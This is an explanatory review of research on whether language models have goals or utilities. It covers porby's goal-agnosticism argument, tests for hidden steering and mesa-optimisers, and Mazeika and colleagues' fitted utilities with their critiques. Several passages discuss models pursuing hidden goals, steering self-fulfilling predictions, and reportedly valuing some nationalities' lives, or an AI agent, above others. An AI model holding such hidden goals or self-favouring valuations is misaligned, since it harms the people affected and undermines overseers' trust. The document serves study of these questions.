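The *FAQ* adds that a random sample of the system's behaviour must have a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable agent that resists correction. By "negligible" porby means something like the chance of guessing a text from its cryptographic hash. To show why this is necessary, he imagines a switch that activates either InertBot, which does nothing, or DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can. The combined machine has no unconditional preferences, because its behaviour depends on the switch, but one of its two settings is disastrous. He compares a language model to a switch with 10⁵⁰⁰ positions (an illustrative number),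 only one of which activates DevilBot.

Taken literally, the definition would exclude everything. A model's outputs are events in the world, so a trivial utility function can always describe the model as preferring worlds that contain exactly those outputs. porby avoids this by asking which utility function describes the system best, and adds in a footnote that a conditional utility function should be among the simplest descriptions.

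Training would produce such a system by tying each preference to the context it belongs to. Suppose a model learns to predict both chess players and players of antichess, who try to lose their pieces. If a preference for losing pieces affects its predictions of ordinary chess, those predictions get worse and training weakens the effect. Each further kind of text, from novels to program output, leaves fewer preferences that could apply to all of the text.

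This depends on the breadth of the corpus. According to porby, a model trained to predict one person in all circumstances would not be goal agnostic. He also concedes that a model trained on all humans could absorb whatever preferences everyone shares, which he finds acceptable. When a prompt gives no hint of who is writing, the model could also default to the leanings of the groups that wrote most of the web text. A prompt that identifies a different sort of writer should then reverse those leanings. If it doesn't, they would begin to look unconditional.

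### Calibration and steering

In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby applies the argument to systems that let people correct them or shut them down. There he assumes an ideal predictor whose output has no systematic deviations from well-calibrated predictions. Such a model can't steer events. To push towards an outcome, it would have to make some tokens more probable than their frequencies warrant. A simple formula for a model that steers is

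q(w | x) ∝ p(w | x) · exp(β·g(x, w)),

where g measures how much the token w advances a goal in the context x, and β how strongly the model pursues it. If q equals p in every context, β is zero.

This is a much stricter condition than ordinary calibration, which pools all answers with the same confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 70% confidence, and 30 of the 50 favourable to a certain company are right, as are 40 of the 50 unfavourable to it. The model is right 70 times out of 100, so it passes as calibrated, although it is too confident in its favourable answers. Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models are usually well calibrated therefore supports porby's assumption but does not establish it.

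Some systematic errors are compatible with the assumption. In the bridge example, most documents gave 1880 instead of 1890, so an ideal predictor of the text would also give the wrong date. Other errors violate the assumption. GPT-4 decoded ciphers into sentences that were more natural than the actual messages, and small models favoured certain shifts even when the letters were random.

Such deviations are preferences about the world only if they depend on the consequences of the words, and not just on the words themselves. Suppose a prompt says that a heritage fund will repair a bridge only if it opened before 1885. A model that preferred that the bridge be repaired would lean towards 1880. If the rule changed to "after 1885", the same model would lean towards 1890. A model that had only learned the wrong year would write 1880 both times. None of the errors described so far is known to depend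 on consequences in this way, though the experiments weren't designed to test for it. Random noise is especially unlikely to be a preference, because it favours no particular outcome.

The boundary between systematic error and preference isn't always sharp. A model might give stories happy endings more often than their authors did, in every genre and with every sort of hero. It might have learned this from skewed text, but "prefers happy endings" would still predict its behaviour in new stories, so the description would not be trivial. But this would be a preference about stories, and would imply nothing about whether the model acts to make people happy.

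porby proposes several tests for steering. In one, researchers cut documents in half, have the model write new second halves and score both the real and the generated versions with many reward functions. If the generated text consistently scores higher on one of them, the model may be pursuing that goal. But nobody can try every possible reward function, and a bias towards happy endings would also produce a gap. Another proposal comes closer to the bridge example. It compares the model's bias at each token with an estimate of how much that token would advance a goal. This requires the true frequencies, which are seldom available, so porby suggests using a base model as the reference for its fine-tuned version. That would reveal only what fine-tuning had added.

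### Characters with goals

A commenter on *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* pointed out that a good enough predictor could imitate a committee of ten clever people talking at 1,000 times human speed. If someone gave the committee network access and a prompt saying that its members want to destroy humanity, it would hardly matter that the predictor itself had no goals.

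porby agreed. He considers goal agnosticism necessary for one route to safety but not sufficient. In the discussion below the *FAQ*, he put his probability of an AI catastrophe at about 30% and attributed 75–80% of that to misuse.

He maintains that it still matters whether a goal belongs to the predictor itself or to a character it plays. Someone has to prompt a predictor into playing a dangerous character, whereas a system with a built-in goal pursues it as soon as it starts running. A predictor prompted to play superhuman chess continues the record of a very strong game. A machine with unlimited computing power that searched for whatever minimised its chance of losing to a human would have no reason to limit itself to chess moves. A predictor also has no incentive to hide its internal workings from researchers, even when it plays a character who lies.

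The reply is weaker for assistants. Post-training makes the same character appear in response to almost every prompt, so in practice the character's leanings hardly depend on the prompt. When researchers measure ChatGPT's preferences, they are probably measuring that character's preferences.

### Is "utility" the right word?

Another commenter objected to porby's vocabulary because utilities in decision theory apply to outcomes or states of the world, and a prediction is neither. porby replied that a system's own behaviour is part of the world, so the system can have preferences about it. He also described a gradual transition between the two kinds of score. A trainer can start by giving points for reaching a distant line, add points for moving forward, then for moving as a person would, and continue until every output has its own score. He sees no stage at which the reward becomes a different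 kind of thing.

The transition shows that the same mathematics covers both cases. But if a system's own outputs count as outcomes, the triviality problem returns, because every system then has a utility function. The commenter's narrower usage is clearer for asking whether a model wants the world to be different. porby was instead checking whether existing theories of utility and reward predict anything alarming about predictors.

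### Predictions that make themselves true

Unlike pre-training text, people react to a model's predictions. Suppose that depositors follow a model's forecasts about their bank. If the model puts the risk of failure below 50%, they leave their money in and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it puts the risk any higher, they withdraw their money and the chance is 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% are then both perfectly calibrated, so a goal could determine which one the model gives without introducing any error. A model that wanted a low loss would forecast 99%, because its average loss would be 0.06 instead of 0.20.

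porby recognises this gap in his argument, which is why his ideal predictor excludes such cases by assumption. For real models, he replies that the prompt and the rest of the training nearly always favour some answer, even when a model has to predict itself. As a weak demonstration, he ran one such prompt eight times on ChatGPT. It answered "mirror" three times, "consistency" twice, and "reflection", "convergence" and "unity" once each. He adds that a model would choose harmful self-fulfilling predictions consistently only if something had already bent it in that direction.

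Skewed training text could lead a model to influence events even if the model has no goal. News reports cover failing banks far more than sound ones. A model that overestimated the risk of failure for this reason might give a higher forecast, cause a bank run and turn out to be right.

porby lists open questions about such cases, including whether a model that never steers elsewhere would also refrain from steering here. He suggests training on trillions of harmless examples, or keeping predictors to subjects such as mathematical proof, where the problem hardly arises. The second option would rule out many uses.

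### Unfamiliar situations

The dense score constrains a model only on text that resembles its training data. In principle, part of the network could predict well throughout training and pursue a goal of its own on other text. Alignment researchers use the term "mesa-optimiser" for a learned process that itself searches for ways to meet an objective.

porby expects predictors to develop internal search of some kind, but doubts that it would acquire a hidden goal. An early version with the wrong goal would make worse predictions, and training would correct it before it became capable of hiding. A later version would have to change its goal very suddenly, and still predict as well as a simpler process without the extra goal.

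In a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, what the network computes at the 32nd token can help it predict the 64th, and training encourages this if it lowers the total loss. Training still scores the output at the 32nd token only against the token that actually follows. A model can therefore plan ahead internally without biasing its output towards a goal. But an architecture with far more computation between input and output might give a hidden goal more room to develop, and porby offers no mathematical limit on what a very capable predictor might do.

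### After reinforcement learning

Instruction tuning keeps the dense score because it applies the pre-training loss to different text, but reinforcement learning often uses a sparser one. If the model is rewarded on a programming task only when the finished code passes its tests, it has to learn many steps that earn no reward until the end. These are the conditions in which porby expects instrumentality to develop.

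In 2023 he thought that post-training had moved ChatGPT and Claude 2 only slightly away from goal agnosticism. He considered GPT-4's loss of calibration an unwanted side effect rather than proof of a goal, but it does mean that the argument from perfect calibration no longer applies. He saw a greater risk in heavy reinforcement learning with distant rewards. Training from scratch on such rewards usually fails, but a capable base model makes success more likely. He guessed that the models would become useless before they became dangerous.

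Since reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is now common, porby's judgment of the 2023 assistants can't settle whether current ones are goal agnostic.

Porby recommends a different way to control a model. Developers would label training text with separate scores for qualities such as niceness and correctness, and users would put the scores they want into the prompt. The model would still only predict text, given those labels. In his invented example, a request for high niceness and very low correctness produces a cheerful explanation that dolphins have thumbs inside their flippers. A model trained to maximise the sum of the two scores could raise one at the expense of the other without anyone noticing. The proposal may preserve goal agnosticism, but only if developers are willing to use it instead of reinforcement learning.

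### What has been tested

In *Implied “utilities” of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, porby expects models with low instrumentality to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal competently outside the training distribution, and to mostly produce nonsense instead. When they do generalise, he expects them to stay closer to the behaviour they were trained for. He wrote that he wanted these expectations tested and that very little data existed. His 2023 posts propose experiments but report no results, partly because he was ill when he had planned to run some of them.

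Other experiments test porby's expectations indirectly. GPT-4's wrong decodings served no apparent goal and drifted towards ordinary English, which is roughly how he expects a predictor to fail. But GPT-4 had been through reinforcement learning, and a direct test would compare models that differ in how dense their training feedback was.

After training on ordinary text, Tice and colleagues' base model chose almost at random between aligned and misaligned actions, showing no sign of a strong built-in goal. Versions trained on extra documents about AIs leaned heavily one way or the other, so a base model can acquire strong leanings through prediction alone. These leanings may depend on the prompts, which told the models that they were AIs. Researchers could test this by giving the same models the same dilemmas with a human in the AI's place. If the leanings disappeared, they would be conditional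 in porby's sense. If they remained, goal agnosticism would be in doubt.

porby expected his own experiments on small models to find no steering, and had a title ready: "An unsurprising failure to elicit model-level instrumental behavior". A negative result of this kind would reveal little about larger models. He considered the tests worth running anyway, because evidence of steering in an existing pure predictor would close off many of the uses he had in mind.

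## How is a utility function fitted to a model's choices, and how well does it fit?

An assistant answers most prompts as the same character, so researchers can give it thousands of choices and check whether its answers are consistent. Mazeika and colleagues did this with 18 open and five proprietary models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. They summarised each model's choices as a list of utilities, then tested whether the utilities predicted choices they had left out of the fit.

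### Choosing the pairs

The list contains 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. In each forced-choice prompt, the researchers presented two of them and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" They put each question to the model 20 times at a temperature of 1, reversing the order of the options in half of the trials. Suppose a model picks a fall in poverty over the kayak in nine of the ten trials where poverty comes first, and in seven of the ten where it comes second. Its estimated probability of preferring the fall in poverty is then 16/20, or 80%.

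Asking about all 124,750 pairs would take almost 2.5 million replies. Mazeika and colleagues instead used about 2N·log₂(N) pairs for N outcomes. With N = 500 this comes to 8,965 pairs, or 7% of the total. Sorting a list of N items takes roughly N·log₂(N) comparisons, so they used about twice as many pairs as they would need if every answer were reliable.

A program selects the pairs. It starts with random pairs in which each outcome appears twice, estimates the utilities and then adds at most 500 pairs per round. It favours pairs whose estimated utilities are close together and whose outcomes have had few comparisons. Chess tournaments match players with similar scores for the same reason, since a game between a grandmaster and a beginner gives little information about how strong either player is. The test of fit uses randomly chosen pairs, so pairs with similar utilities don't dominate it.

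Later studies have changed some of these design choices. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used only 144 scenarios, so it could ask about all 10,296 pairs ten times each. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used a list of 500 items and read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model, which removes the chance variation that comes from sampling only a few answers.

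### The Thurstonian model

A model that picks the fall in poverty in 16 trials out of 20 doesn't fit a utility function in the strict sense, because a fixed ranking would produce the same choice every time. Random utility models allow for such wavering. In the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². On every trial, the chooser in effect draws one value for each option and picks the higher. (This is a statistical description, and nobody claims that the network makes such draws.)

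If the two draws are independent, their difference also follows a bell curve, with mean μx − μy and variance σx² + σy². The chooser picks x whenever the difference is positive, so

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean of 0.92 and the new species a mean of 0.31, both with a variance of 0.25. The difference of 0.61, divided by √0.5, is 0.86, and Φ(0.86) is about 81%. If both variances were 1, the same means would give only 67%. The fitting algorithm adjusts 500 means and 500 variances until the predicted probabilities are as close as possible to the observed ones.

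These numbers constrain the choices. If a kayak has a mean of −0.30 and the same variance of 0.25, the utility function predicts that the model will choose the new species over the kayak 81% of the time and the fall in poverty over the kayak 96% of the time. If the model actually chose the fall in poverty in only 60% of those trials, the fit would be worse. A preference cycle can never fit, because the option with the higher mean always has a probability above 50% of being chosen.

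The means also carry more information than a ranking, because their spacing depends on how often the model chooses differently when given the same pair of options. If it always made the same choice for each pair, the data would determine only their order.

The assumption of independence, which Mazeika and colleagues state in the preprint version, won't always hold. A model's choices may vary when it is offered a car or $10,000, or a car or $10,100, but it will presumably always take $10,100 over $10,000. If the two sums have mean utilities of 0.50 and 0.52, each with a variance of 0.25, the formula gives the model only a 51% chance of choosing the larger sum. The standard measure of fit would not detect this error, because it counts a prediction as correct whenever it falls on the same side of 50% as the observed choice.

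### Results for GPT-4o and random answers

Mazeika and colleagues report three main measures. Average confidence is the share of trials won by the more popular option in a pair, averaged over all pairs. Held-out accuracy is the share of new pairs for which the fitted utilities predict the more popular option. The cycle rate is the probability that three randomly chosen outcomes form a preference cycle.

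As a baseline without preferences, the researchers ran the same procedure on random answers. GPT-4o's average confidence was 90.3%, compared with 58.7% for the random answers, and its held-out accuracy was 92.0%, compared with 50.3%. Random answers score above 50% on confidence because the more common side in 20 coin tosses comes up 11.8 times on average. If the held-out pairs are typical, GPT-4o's utilities would predict its choice in about 115,000 of the 124,750 pairs.

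The cycle rates are harder to interpret, and their exact values deserve some caution. The paper states that they fall below 1% in the largest models, but the logarithm of GPT-4o's rate is given as −1.61, which is about 2.5% in base 10, the base used in the paper's plot. The logarithm for random answers is −0.484, or about 33%, although coin tosses should produce cycles only 25% of the time. GPT-4o's rate is far below chance either way.

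Coherence also rose with general ability, measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects. The correlation with MMLU was 0.87 for confidence, 0.76 for held-out accuracy and −0.79 for the logarithm of the cycle rate. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as evidence that value systems emerge with scale. Better comprehension probably contributes, since a model has to understand two sentences before it can rank them consistently. Someone with poor Finnish would give inconsistent answers to a questionnaire in Finnish, whatever their values were.

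### Other ways to get the same scores

Random answers are a weak opponent. The table adds three invented choosers, with scores calculated for a list of 500 outcomes:

| Chooser | Average confidence | Held-out accuracy | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 92.0% | about 2.5% |
| random answers | 58.7% | 50.3% | about 33% |
| fixed but arbitrary answer for each pair | 100% | about 50% | 25% |
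| six tiers, random answers within each tier | 93% | 92% | 0.7% |
| always the longer sentence | 100% | nearly 100% | 0% |

A chooser with a fixed but arbitrary answer for each pair would have strong leanings but no overall ranking. GPT-4o's high accuracy and low cycle rate show that it isn't like this. This is a substantial result because it means GPT-4o's choices don't come from thousands of unrelated habits picked up from different parts of the training text.

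A bias that applies to every sentence, however, would pass all three tests. If a program always picked the longer sentence, or always picked the more cheerful one, a utility function would fit its choices almost perfectly. A good fit shows that one score per outcome explains the choices, but not what the score measures.

GPT-4o's scores don't establish a fine ranking of the 500 outcomes, because a coarse ranking can also produce high accuracy. Suppose a model sorts the outcomes into six equal groups, such as disasters, chores, small gifts and great benefits to humanity. It always prefers the better group and chooses at random within each group. A utility function fitted to its choices could predict every choice between groups, which make up about 83% of random pairs, and half of the rest by luck, for an accuracy of about 92%. GPT-4o's errors could equally be near-ties spread evenly over the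 list. Measuring accuracy within narrow categories would help distinguish near-ties from coarse groups.

### Narrower lists and newer models

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) comes close to such a test. Zhou and Ackerman fitted Thurstonian utilities to seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, separately for each of four lists. Three lists describe saving some number of people or animals, grouped by religion, species or country, and the fourth contains 136 policy proposals. They asked about each pair in both orders at temperature 0 and set aside 5% of the pairs for testing. Across the 28 fits, held-out accuracy averaged 94.4% and was never below 88.9%.

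The numbers in the first three lists make many of the pairs easy. Within a single group, the models almost always assigned a higher utility to saving more members, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998 between number and utility. The policy list has no such numbers, but average accuracy on it was still 92.1%. Even there, ranking progressive proposals above conservative ones would be enough to decide many of the pairs. The study makes it less likely that a coarse ranking fully explains the accuracy, but doesn't rule it out.

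Zhou and Ackerman's results also weaken the link between coherence and scale. The smallest model they name by size, Qwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, averaged 93.6%, about the same as the rest. The basic finding that models make coherent forced choices has held up well in newer models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested models' choices against six conditions from choice theory, including completeness and transitivity, and found that open and frontier models largely satisfied them.

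### Confidence and completeness

Mazeika and colleagues use rising confidence as a proxy for completeness. The proxy is weak because a model that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences with a confidence of only 50%. A second problem, which they acknowledge, is that decisive choices might still be arbitrary, like those of the third chooser in the table. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* avoids this problem by calculating decisiveness from the fitted means. An arbitrary chooser would score poorly on this measure, since no set of means can reproduce its answers.

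A pair that the model can't compare at all would violate completeness. Decision theorists use a small bonus to distinguish this from indifference. Someone who is indifferent between a job in Paris and a job in Rome should take the Paris job if it pays one euro more, while someone who can't compare the two may remain undecided. A single forced choice doesn't reveal the difference, because the model has to name a letter in either case.

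Removing the neutral answer can also change the result. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared two rating scales for the value of lives in different countries. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, a model's scores were fairly uniform across countries. On a four-point scale without one, the scores formed a hierarchy much like the one Mazeika and colleagues found with forced choices. The forced choice may turn a negligible leaning into a ranking, or the neutral option may hide a real leaning by letting the model give the answer its post-training favours. The comparison is consistent with both interpretations, but it shows that a forced choice measures which way a model leans when it can't abstain.

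### Order effects

Averaging over the two orders also discards information. A model that always answers "A" chooses each option ten times out of 20, the same result expected on average from random choice. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) makes this point about a near-neutral score for a Claude Opus model on questions of taste, such as choosing a name for a café. Without the results for each order, the score could reflect either indifference or a habit of picking one position.

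A model's habit of choosing by position can be strong. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which models chose between two texts. One model picked the first text in only 11% of trials and another in 92%. In the median run, position decided 40% of the items. The problem must be smaller for GPT-4o's choices between outcomes, because its average confidence was 90.3% and a pair decided by position has a confidence of 50%. Even if the model was certain about all the other pairs, position can have decided at most about 19% of them all.

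Mazeika and colleagues argue that these remaining order effects reflect indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. In pairs where neither option clearly won, GPT-4o tended to favour "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Averaging over both orders also improved the utilities' predictions of held-out choices across many models.

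The example with the car is persuasive, but the improvement in fit is weaker evidence than claimed. Suppose a model has a constant bias towards answering "A", worth 0.2 units of utility. It will then answer "A" in both orders whenever the outcomes' mean utilities are less than 0.2 apart, even if it slightly prefers one of them. Averaging over the two orders would improve the fit here too, because it cancels any constant bias, whatever the cause. The two explanations differ only for close pairs, where one implies a tie and the other a small preference hidden by the bias.

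The researchers reply that order effects don't matter as long as the averaged choices fit a utility function well. This is reasonable for estimating a ranking, but predicting a single answer still requires knowing the order of the options.

### Lotteries

Mazeika and colleagues also included lotteries among the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They fitted a utility U(L) to each lottery and compared it with the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. With the means used above, an even chance of the fall in poverty or the kayak should have a utility of (0.92 − 0.30)/2 = 0.31. The discovery of the new species has the same mean, so the model should have no preference between it and the lottery. If the lottery's fitted utility were 0.51 instead, the error would be 0.20.

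The average error was smaller in more capable models, and its correlation with MMLU scores was −0.87. In the paper's plot, the error falls from about 1 to roughly 0.3. With variances of 0.25, an error of 0.3 can turn a 50–50 choice into a 66–34 one, so the best models come closer to the expected utility property but don't meet it exactly.

Some lotteries were implicit, meaning the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should equal the average utility of each possible Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances. More capable models again tended to have smaller errors, though the correlation was weaker (−0.68). The researchers conclude that models combine their utilities with beliefs about how likely events are, and don't just do arithmetic on the numbers in a prompt.

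The Thurstonian fit does not guarantee this agreement. The spacing of the means comes from how inconsistently a model chooses between guaranteed outcomes, while its choices between gambles reflect how it treats risk. However, a model that scored only the tone of sentences could produce some of the same pattern. A sentence that offers an even chance of something good or something dull is moderately cheerful, so such a model would also put the gamble somewhere in the middle. Changing the odds makes the test stricter. At a 90% chance of the fall in poverty, the gamble's utility should rise to 0.80, and at 10% it should drop to −0.18.

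### Rewording the questions

If the utilities came from the wording of the prompt, they should change when the wording does. In their robustness checks, Mazeika and colleagues repeated the measurement on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with several kinds of variation:

- translations into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish
- altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors
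- different phrasings of the question
- other labels for the options, such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2"
- long software-engineering logs placed before the question

The fitted means remained highly correlated throughout. Changing the temperature also made almost no difference (correlations above 0.99), though GPT-4o's means were more sensitive to the number of samples per question. These results are good evidence that the utilities don't depend on superficial features of the prompt. They are also evidence that the models aren't following a crude rule such as choosing the longer sentence, since translation changes the lengths.

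Even when utilities from two versions of the test are highly correlated, many pairs can reverse order. If the utilities follow bell curves with a correlation of r, the share of pairs that keep their order is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For a correlation of 0.95 this is 90%, so around 12,500 of the 124,750 pairs would reverse. Most of them would be pairs with similar utilities, so the reversals would matter little for the overall ranking, though they matter a good deal to anyone interested in one particular comparison.

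Language can have a larger effect in other tests. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* repeated 18 dilemmas in English translation with eight models and found that translation changed the models' profiles, though some relations between models stayed the same.

One kind of rewording did change the utilities substantially. Mazeika and colleagues began some prompts by telling the model that it was a particular politician. The utilities for the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of 0.13. The method can therefore detect real differences, and one network can produce very different utilities for different characters, as we would expect from porby's account of conditional preferences.

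### Comparing models

Each outcome describes a change from a starting point that the prompt doesn't specify. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model that believes cancer has already been cured might assign a low utility to news of a cure, even if it ranks health above everything else. They found little sign of such distortions in practice but warn that utilities from different models aren't perfectly comparable, which affects any claim that one model values an outcome more than another does.

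### New outcomes and hidden states

The held-out pairs are new combinations of outcomes already used in the fit. By the end of the fit, the average outcome has appeared in about 36 comparisons, and its mean and variance can take whatever values best match those comparisons. The fitted utilities imply nothing about outcomes outside the original 500. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue on these grounds that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices proves little, and that values should extend to new cases. They built a harder test by making outcomes from the original list gradually better or worse.

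A formula that calculated an outcome's utility from its content could in principle make such predictions. Mazeika and colleagues looked for one inside the models. They gave a model one outcome at a time and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They then trained a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, to predict the outcome's mean and variance.

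In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe's utilities predicted the model's choices little better than chance. They did much better in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, and in the largest models they came close to the accuracy of the freely fitted utilities. Predictions also improved in later layers. The researchers conclude that larger models contain internal representations of utility.

The trend with size also has a less interesting explanation. If a small model's choices follow no clear ranking, a probe has little to find. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B has a weight for each of the 4,096 entries in a hidden state, so it could match almost any 500 utilities exactly. Testing it on new pairs of familiar outcomes would then mostly repeat the original test of fit. Only tests on outcomes left out of the probe's training could show that it had found something general.

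Even a probe that passed this test would show only that the hidden states contain the information. A network that reads a sentence about an asteroid strike probably encodes that the event is bad, just as it encodes that the sentence is in English, but this information may not affect its choice. To find out whether it does, researchers could shift the hidden states in the direction the probe identifies and see whether the model's choices change accordingly.

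## What do the fitted utilities favour, and are those values inherited from the training text?

Fitted utilities put different outcomes on one scale, so researchers can compare a kayak with a cure for a disease, or a life saved in Japan with one saved in the United States. In the best-known result from Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o's choices imply that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also found that more capable models have more similar utilities, and suspect that overlapping pre-training text is the cause.

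### Exchange rates between lives

To compare countries, Mazeika and colleagues wrote outcomes about saving different numbers of people in each country from terminal illness. They fitted utilities to a model's forced choices and then drew a curve through each country's utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Here N is the number of people saved, b is the utility of saving one person, and a determines how fast utility grows with N. Because of the logarithm, saving 10 people instead of 1 adds as much utility as saving 1,000 instead of 100.

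The exchange rate between two countries is the number of people saved in one that has the same utility as saving one person in the other. In an invented example, saving N people has a utility of a ln N + b, where a is 0.25 for both countries and b is 0.58 for Japan and 0 for the United States. Saving one Japanese person then has a utility of 0.58. Saving N Americans has the same utility when 0.25 ln N = 0.58, so N = e^2.32, or about 10.

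The preference behind this rate is milder than it sounds. If each outcome has a variance of 0.25, a model with these utilities would save one Japanese person over one American 79% of the time. The rate is high mainly because the curves are so flat. The same gap of 0.58 gives very different rates when a changes:

| a | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 330 |

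An extreme rate can therefore come from a modest preference for one country over another and a weak response to the number of lives. If the two countries' slopes differ, the rate also changes with the number of lives. With a slope of 0.35 for the United States, one Japanese life is worth about five American lives, but 100 Japanese lives are worth about 141 American lives. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions to get one figure per pair of countries.

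GPT-4o's ranking of countries had Nigeria, Pakistan and India at the top and Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States at the bottom. A similar ranking of religions implied that one atheist life was worth roughly ten Christian lives. Another experiment compared individuals using quality-adjusted life years (one is a year in full health). GPT-4o's choices ranked a year for "you" above a year for a middle-class American, and a year for another AI agent above one for Donald Trump, Elon Musk or Vladimir Putin.

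If asked directly, GPT-4o may deny valuing one nationality above another, though not necessarily to conceal a preference. The question is familiar and has a stock answer, which post-training probably reinforces. A choice between 10 people from one country and 15 from another has no stock answer, and the prompt doesn't let the model call it a tie. The ten-to-one rate comes from a curve fitted to many replies and doesn't appear in any single reply.

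### What the prompt leaves open

The prompt presents the two outcomes as "observations about the state of the world" and doesn't specify that choosing one group means letting the other die. A model could therefore compare them as pieces of news, and how good a piece of news is depends on what one already believes. A report that 100 people have recovered from malaria is good news in Nigeria, where the disease is common, but in Norway it would suggest an outbreak.

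One critic reran the experiment with the released code and then changed the wording, so that each option named both the people who would be saved and the people who would die. GPT-4o's exchange rates moved much closer to one:

| | Original wording | Wording that states who dies |
|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The groups stayed in the same order, but each gap between them shrank by more than two thirds on the logarithmic scale of the curves. This happened either because the model leaned less towards one group or because it responded more strongly to the numbers.

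Mazeika replied that he had meant the question to be about the state of the world that a piece of news implies, and that a different question can reasonably produce different utilities. He agreed that the paper should have been clearer about whether one outcome excludes the other. He also pointed out that people die of terminal illness everywhere, so the malaria example doesn't apply, and that adding "who would otherwise die" to the prompt had barely changed the rates. But if the question is about news, the answers don't establish that GPT-4o would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person, although the paper's wording suggests that it would.

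The experiment with individuals is also ambiguous because the model may have taken "you" to mean a person. If it did, the high value for "you" is weak evidence of selfishness. In a smaller test on GPT-4o mini, the critic found that a year of health for "you" had a much higher utility than a year for "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)".

### Objections to the curves

The critic also objected to fitting in two steps. The first step gives every outcome its own utility, without requiring that more of a good thing be better, and it sometimes ranked $600,000 above $800,000. Mazeika answered that some misordering is normal in noisy data, and that it mostly disappears when researchers ask about every pair. Fitting the utilities without that requirement also let his team check whether they followed a logarithmic curve, instead of assuming that they did. Most followed it closely,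 and the team dropped any group whose mean squared error exceeded 0.05.

This defence of the curves is fair within the range of the data, but some of the rates may lie outside that range. The quantities in the experiment with individuals ran from about 0.1 to 10 years, so no question offered one person more than 100 times as much as another. Mazeika and colleagues plot the resulting rates on a scale from 0.00001 to 1,000. Any rate beyond 100 to one depends on extending the curves past the quantities the model compared.

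### Newer models and other settings

A later replication applied the same method to models released in 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. Most valued white lives much less than other lives (about one-twentieth as much in GPT-5) and men less than women. Grok 4 Fast valued the groups almost equally in both comparisons. The results for immigrants suggest that some of these values depend more on the wording than on the people described. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of all the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second lowest, although the two terms refer to largely the same people.

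The replication shows that GPT-4o isn't the only model with lopsided rates, but it reused the original prompt, so it can't resolve the objections to the wording. Zhou and Ackerman used similar lists of lives with seven newer models, but even a close fit to the answers from one prompt wouldn't show that the rates are stable across prompts.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested how stable fitted utilities are. They put the choices inside a larger task, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script, and let the model reason for up to 768 tokens before it chose. They used 50 outcomes and five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The broad ranking of different kinds of outcome stayed the same, but the ranking within a subject varied substantially, and the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47.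 A shift of that size would turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one, and could reverse a rate of two to one.

Mazeika has said that letting models reason before they answer brings the rates much closer to one, though the conference version of the paper doesn't report this experiment. If that result holds, the published rates describe answers given without reasoning. Some deployed systems answer that way, but one that had to make decisions about lives would probably reason first.

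### Time, power and changes to preferences

Mazeika and colleagues also offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model chose half the time. If that sum is $2,000, the discount factor is 0.5. A hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + kn) for a delay of n months, fitted GPT-4o's discount factors closely, while an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic curve fitted better for models with higher MMLU scores (the correlation between score and error was −0.58). The exponential curve's error had almost no correlation with score (0.09), although they write that its fit got worse as scores rose.

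People also tend to discount hyperbolically, so a model could have learned the pattern from human writing. The pattern does not fit well with the idea of a coherent long-term planner. With k = 0.05 per month, a hyperbolic discounter takes $1,000 now over $1,200 in six months, because the later sum is worth only $923 today. If both payments are delayed by five years, their present values are $250 and $279, so the same discounter prefers to wait for the larger sum but will switch to the smaller one as the dates approach, which an exponential discounter would never do.

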